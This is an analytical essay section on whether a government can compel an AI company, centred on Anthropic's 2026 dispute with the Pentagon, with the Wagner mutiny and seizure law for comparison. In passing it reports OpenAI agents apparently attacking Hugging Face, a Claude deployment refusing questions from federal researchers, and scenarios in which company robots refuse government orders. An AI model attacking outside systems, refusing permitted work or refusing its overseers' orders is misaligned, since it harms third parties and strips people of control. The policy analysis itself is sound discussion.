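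By 2023 Russia depended on Wagner in the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut. On 5 May Prigozhin threatened to withdraw his men because they lacked ammunition, and two days later he said the authorities had promised him all he needed. In June the Defence Ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence. He refused and began a mutiny on 23 June. His men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. They met little resistance on the ground but shot down several military aircraft. He turned back the next day after Belarus's president helped arrange a deal.

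*The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing Western officials, that Prigozhin had planned to capture Russia's two top military leaders but had to act early because the security service found out. If so, this fits the argument that plots involving many people are vulnerable to informers. But the service had only about two days' warning before the mutiny, and Wagner's column got within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, by Prigozhin's account. No senior commander openly joined him. Wagner later handed its heavy weapons to the army, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny.

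The Wagner case shows that a government can know all about a private force and still let it become dangerous, and that trying to control the force can set off a revolt. Wagner's mutiny is weaker evidence about whether such a revolt could succeed. Prigozhin had at most 25,000 men, by his own count, and relied on the Defence Ministry for money and shells. A company with its own robot factories might need neither, although the factories would give the army more targets.

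## Whether a government could compel an AI company to obey

When Russia's Defence Ministry ordered Wagner's men to sign contracts with it, Prigozhin responded with a mutiny. An AI company without an armed force can't do that, but it can still refuse to do what a government wants. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what the US government can do to an AI company that refuses, and how well those measures work.

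### From contracts to seizure

A government usually begins by offering a company money under a contract that contains the government's terms, and the company can decline to sign. Licences give officials more power, because a company can't legally export certain chips or launch a satellite without one. Officials can also stop buying from the company and tell their contractors to do the same. They can go further and try to order the company to supply something, to buy part of the company or to take it over.

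| Tool | What it can get | Main limit in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Terms the company accepts | The company may refuse |
| Licence | Conditions on regulated activities | Training an AI model needs no federal licence |
| Exclusion from procurement | Financial pressure | Officials must keep to the statute and the Constitution |
| Defense Production Act order | Priority for the government's orders | It may not cover a changed product |
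| Part-ownership | Votes, a board seat or a veto | The company normally has to agree |
| Nationalisation | The whole company | Congress must authorise it, and owners are due compensation |
| Temporary seizure | Buildings, equipment and files | The president needs legal authority, usually from Congress |

The Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence. Its main provision lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before any others. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives.

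It is unclear whether such an order could make a company remove limits from its AI. Regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale, or for an item it doesn't supply. An AI company could argue that its limits on use are part of its usual terms, and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could reply that it wants the same model under a different contract. That reply is more convincing if the limits are only in the contract than if they are trained into the model.

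The Act is also weaker than it used to be. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers are temporary, so a president who wanted to use them against an AI company would need Congress to keep them in force. They lapsed in October 1990, while American troops were gathering for the Gulf War, and Congress didn't restore them until August 1991. The 2018 renewal ran until September 2025, and Congress then passed only a short extension.

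In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills without approval from Congress, a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

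Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. Truman gave back the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

A president can act quickly when there is a law to rely on. In April 1944 Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to obey a wartime labour order. President Roosevelt claimed authority under a law passed the year before, and soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office.

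A president would probably need a new law to nationalise an AI company, and the Fifth Amendment would entitle its owners to fair compensation. In the earlier bargaining example, the company was worth $10 trillion, more than the federal government spends in a year. Seizing the company temporarily would cost less, because the government would owe something closer to rent.

It is easier for a government to become a part-owner if the company wants money. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, mostly by turning promised grants into shares. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the stake gave it little control. A much smaller stake can give a government more control if it comes with special rights. A Chinese state-backed investor owns 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind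 TikTok, and appoints one of the subsidiary's directors. The US government also has a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

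In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to make the model available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop two of them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged draft wording for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

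Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it didn't, he would stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it and designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from some or all defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

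Amodei (2026) answered on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He first described the work that the armed forces and intelligence agencies already did with Claude, then gave a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes the statement's central passage in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*.

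He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's AI too unreliable to control them, though he accepted that they might prove critical for national defence. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same day that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. If that was true, the two sides were arguing about who should decide, and no planned operation depended on the answer. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits that day.

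The Pentagon also suspected that Anthropic's objections went further. Thompson quotes a Semafor report that an Anthropic official had discussed the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with an executive at Palantir, whose software included Claude. The executive thought Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon so. Anthropic denied objecting. The court record describes what seems to be the same conversation, and Michael could not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use.

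On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had yet contacted it directly about the state of the negotiations.

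That evening OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for classified work. It accepted the Pentagon's wording on lawful purposes, but said its contract and technical safeguards would keep its models from conducting mass domestic surveillance or directing autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater".

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

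### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different places. The main rulings so far are these:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Suspends Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law while the case continues |
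| 27 August | California court | Finds the government's main actions unlawful and grants a permanent injunction |
| 25 September | Washington court | Upholds the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

In April, the Washington judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and thought the likely harm to one company was "relatively contained" by comparison, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

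In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that the first law didn't apply. Congress passed it to protect military systems from sabotage by an "adversary", and the government had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The law also didn't let Hegseth forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

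In one of its claims, Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. *Youngstown* may therefore protect a company much better against a president who seizes it than against one who stops buying from it.

The second law covers risks from "any person", so the Washington majority decided that it applied even if Anthropic had no hostile intentions, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority accepted the government's evidence about two incidents. In one, researchers at a federal agency put questions to Claude that it would not answer.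 In the other, Anthropic said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law required malicious intent too.

Lin had considered what appears to be the same refusal and thought it unimportant. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined to answer some questions, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

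The courts also disagree about the government's motive. The Washington majority decided that the government designated Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, and that its public advocacy played no part. Michael's memo recommending the designation gives some support to both courts, since he complains in it about both Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

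The Washington ruling gives the government a much more useful tool. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that officials might now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do. The ruling also left Anthropic excluded despite its victory in California, because the government only had to win one case, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes.

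On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies would stop building safeguards into their AI if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending in late November.

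### What the pressure achieved

Hegseth's ultimatum was a threat meant to compel, in Schelling's sense. It had a deadline and a precise demand, but no believable assurance that compliance would end the matter. Lin concluded from a later government filing that Anthropic couldn't have escaped punishment by accepting the terms, because officials would still have worried that it might secretly alter its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon did not get unrestricted use of Claude.

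Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because most of its customers are elsewhere. It estimated that the government's actions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. A loss of $5 billion, for example, would be about 8 per cent of the annual rate that Reuters reported for July. Hegseth's ban on all business with defence contractors was far more dangerous, and the measure most likely to force Anthropic to give in, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google host Claude and also have Pentagon contracts. Thompson thought the ban would "decimate" Anthropic if officials enforced it literally. But it was also one of the hardest measures to defend in court. Thompson doubted that the law allowed literal enforcement, and Lin later agreed that it didn't.

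The Pentagon needed much longer to replace Claude than to ban it. Some civilian agencies blocked it within hours. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and according to Mondaq, all activities involving them had to end by 30 September. That date was seven months after Trump's order, more than twice the longest switching time in the bargaining example. The deadline also doesn't prove that every department met it. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills.

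Despite this dependence, Anthropic did not coerce the government. It asserted a veto over two uses of its own product, but it never threatened force or other harm to get its way, and it had little means of enforcing the veto. Lin found that once the Pentagon or a contractor had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what users asked it. Each new version was a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested before use. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he spoke only of the risk from updates.

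The Washington judges still thought that Anthropic could constrain operations through its training methods. That is possible, because a model can refuse requests even when it runs on a computer its developer can't reach. But Anthropic had much less control over the Pentagon's copies of Claude than a company would need to stop and restart a country's ports. So although the case is good evidence about a government's power over a supplier it can replace in a few months, we can't infer much from it about a firm that controls essential machines remotely.

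### Should a company be able to refuse?

Thompson argues that power matters more than law in such a dispute. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have good reason to destroy the company. Thompson accepts that current AI is nowhere near that powerful, but Amodei expects it to become so. If it does, Thompson writes, Amodei's company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove him.

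He presents this as a description of how states behave and says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed. But he does take a side, since he would rather leave such decisions to an elected president and Congress than to Amodei. He shares some of Amodei's concern about surveillance, but thinks the remedy is new laws and better oversight.

Thompson's prediction is plausible for a company that could defeat an army. It fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei was offering to help the Pentagon replace the company. A company building an independent power base would be more likely to make itself hard to replace.

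Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, objects on democratic grounds. In a post that Thompson quotes, Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He also thinks that seemingly simple limits would involve a supplier in military decisions. If the supplier allowed autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, someone would have to decide whether that included protecting a ship during an attack on an enemy. Luckey has an interest in the answer, since Anduril makes autonomous weapons. He also helps lead Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future military technology that Hegseth set up in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

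In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he doesn't think the company should keep control over lawful uses of its AI if the armed forces rely on it for their missions.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel defends a company's right to refuse. He thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have declined to buy from a company that wanted a veto, but should not have tried to destroy the company. He also rejects Thompson's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is more like industrialisation, which changed almost everything people made and did. He argues that governments didn't need absolute control over industry to remain in charge, because they could regulate its dangerous uses. According to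 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Patel also joined a brief filed in Washington in support of Anthropic.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, also defends the right to refuse. The case for it is strong when a government can go to another supplier, because one company's refusal does the public little harm. It is much weaker when there is no substitute, because the refusal would limit what elected officials could do, whatever the company's motives.

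The economics writer Noah Smith asks who should hold ultimate power if AI becomes a decisive weapon. Voters can't remove an executive who starts with good intentions and then changes his mind. They can remove an elected president, but a president who controlled the weapon might use it to avoid the next election.

### Nationalisation or a voluntary promise

Some people think the government should take charge of advanced AI before companies become so powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no start-up should control a technology that could decide wars. Supporters of nationalisation can now also point out that OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents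 had probably attacked Hugging Face. That delay is a good argument for outside supervision, but nationalisation would not make the agents more reliable, because many of the same engineers would still have to solve the problem.

Nationalising an AI company would end its ability to coerce the government, and the public would receive its profits. But a single national project would have no rivals to inspect its systems, so officials would find it harder to notice if the project was failing.

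For now the US government has chosen a much milder approach. On 29 September 2026, four days after Anthropic lost in Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

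The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding". If a company broke its promises, officials would have only the tools they already had. The auditors could still help detect problems early, but only if they were free to report their findings to someone outside the company.

### What soldiers could take

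Suppose Congress authorises a seizure and soldiers enter an AI company's offices and data centres. They would have the buildings and the chips, and they could copy the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. With enough chips and competent engineers, the government could keep the model running without its developer.

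To command the company's robots, the government would probably also need the secret key used to sign their software. Manufacturers commonly build machines to accept an update only if it carries a digital signature made with such a key. Without it, the government couldn't send the robots its own software, and might own millions of machines that it couldn't command. A judge could jail an engineer for refusing to hand over the key, but couldn't recover a key that somebody had destroyed. A government could reduce this risk by making companies deposit a copy before they sold the robots, although anyone who stole the copy could then take over the fleet.

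A government would find it harder to seize a company's staff than its keys. Outside a military draft, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, would stop the US government from forcing engineers to stay. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company agreed to reinstate him. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but if those employees had left, it would have had little of the company left to run.

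Soldiers could not have solved that problem for the board. A government might persuade engineers to stay with money or an appeal to patriotism, and it would need fewer of them if AI did most of the research. Until then, if the engineers left, a seized model would keep working but might soon fall behind foreign rivals' models.

Operations abroad also make a company harder to compel. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. But Nexperia finished most of its chips at a Chinese plant. China blocked exports from the plant, carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips, and the Chinese subsidiary stopped obeying headquarters. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. An American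 AI company whose robots came from factories in China could be just as hard to take over, even if all its executives lived in the United States.

A company forced to cooperate may also do the work badly. An engineer who opposed a takeover could follow every written instruction and still not mention a fault. The government told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgements. Officials feared this from a company that wanted their business, and they would have much more reason to fear it from one working under a Defense Production Act order.

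### If compulsion succeeds

If a government overcame all of these obstacles, its leader might command the machines that the company had used to threaten the government, and few people would be left who could refuse an unlawful order. Such a leader could use mass surveillance to identify opponents and autonomous weapons to act against them, which are the two uses that Anthropic refused. Parnell denied that the Pentagon wanted either, but he could not speak for later governments.

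The Anthropic dispute gives some reason to worry about how officials would use stronger powers. If Lin is right, they used a law against sabotage to punish a critic. The Washington court rejected that account of their motives, but its ruling would let a future administration exclude a company without showing that the company meant harm. A president who could seize companies on similar grounds might take over one that had refused to help him spy on his opponents.

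Jackson raised a more general version of this concern in *Youngstown*. He suspected that the framers of the Constitution had left out broad emergency powers because they feared that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Congress could guard against this by requiring a vote and a court order before any seizure, limiting the seizure to a few months, and giving several bodies joint control of the machines. Having rival suppliers would also help, because seizing one company would not give the president control of every AI system.

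These safeguards take time, and a company whose robots were already refusing orders might use that time to arm them or move its keys abroad. Congress could instead let the president seize the machines first and seek approval within 30 days. He would then control them while Congress was deciding, and if it rejected the seizure, it would have to rely on him to give them back.
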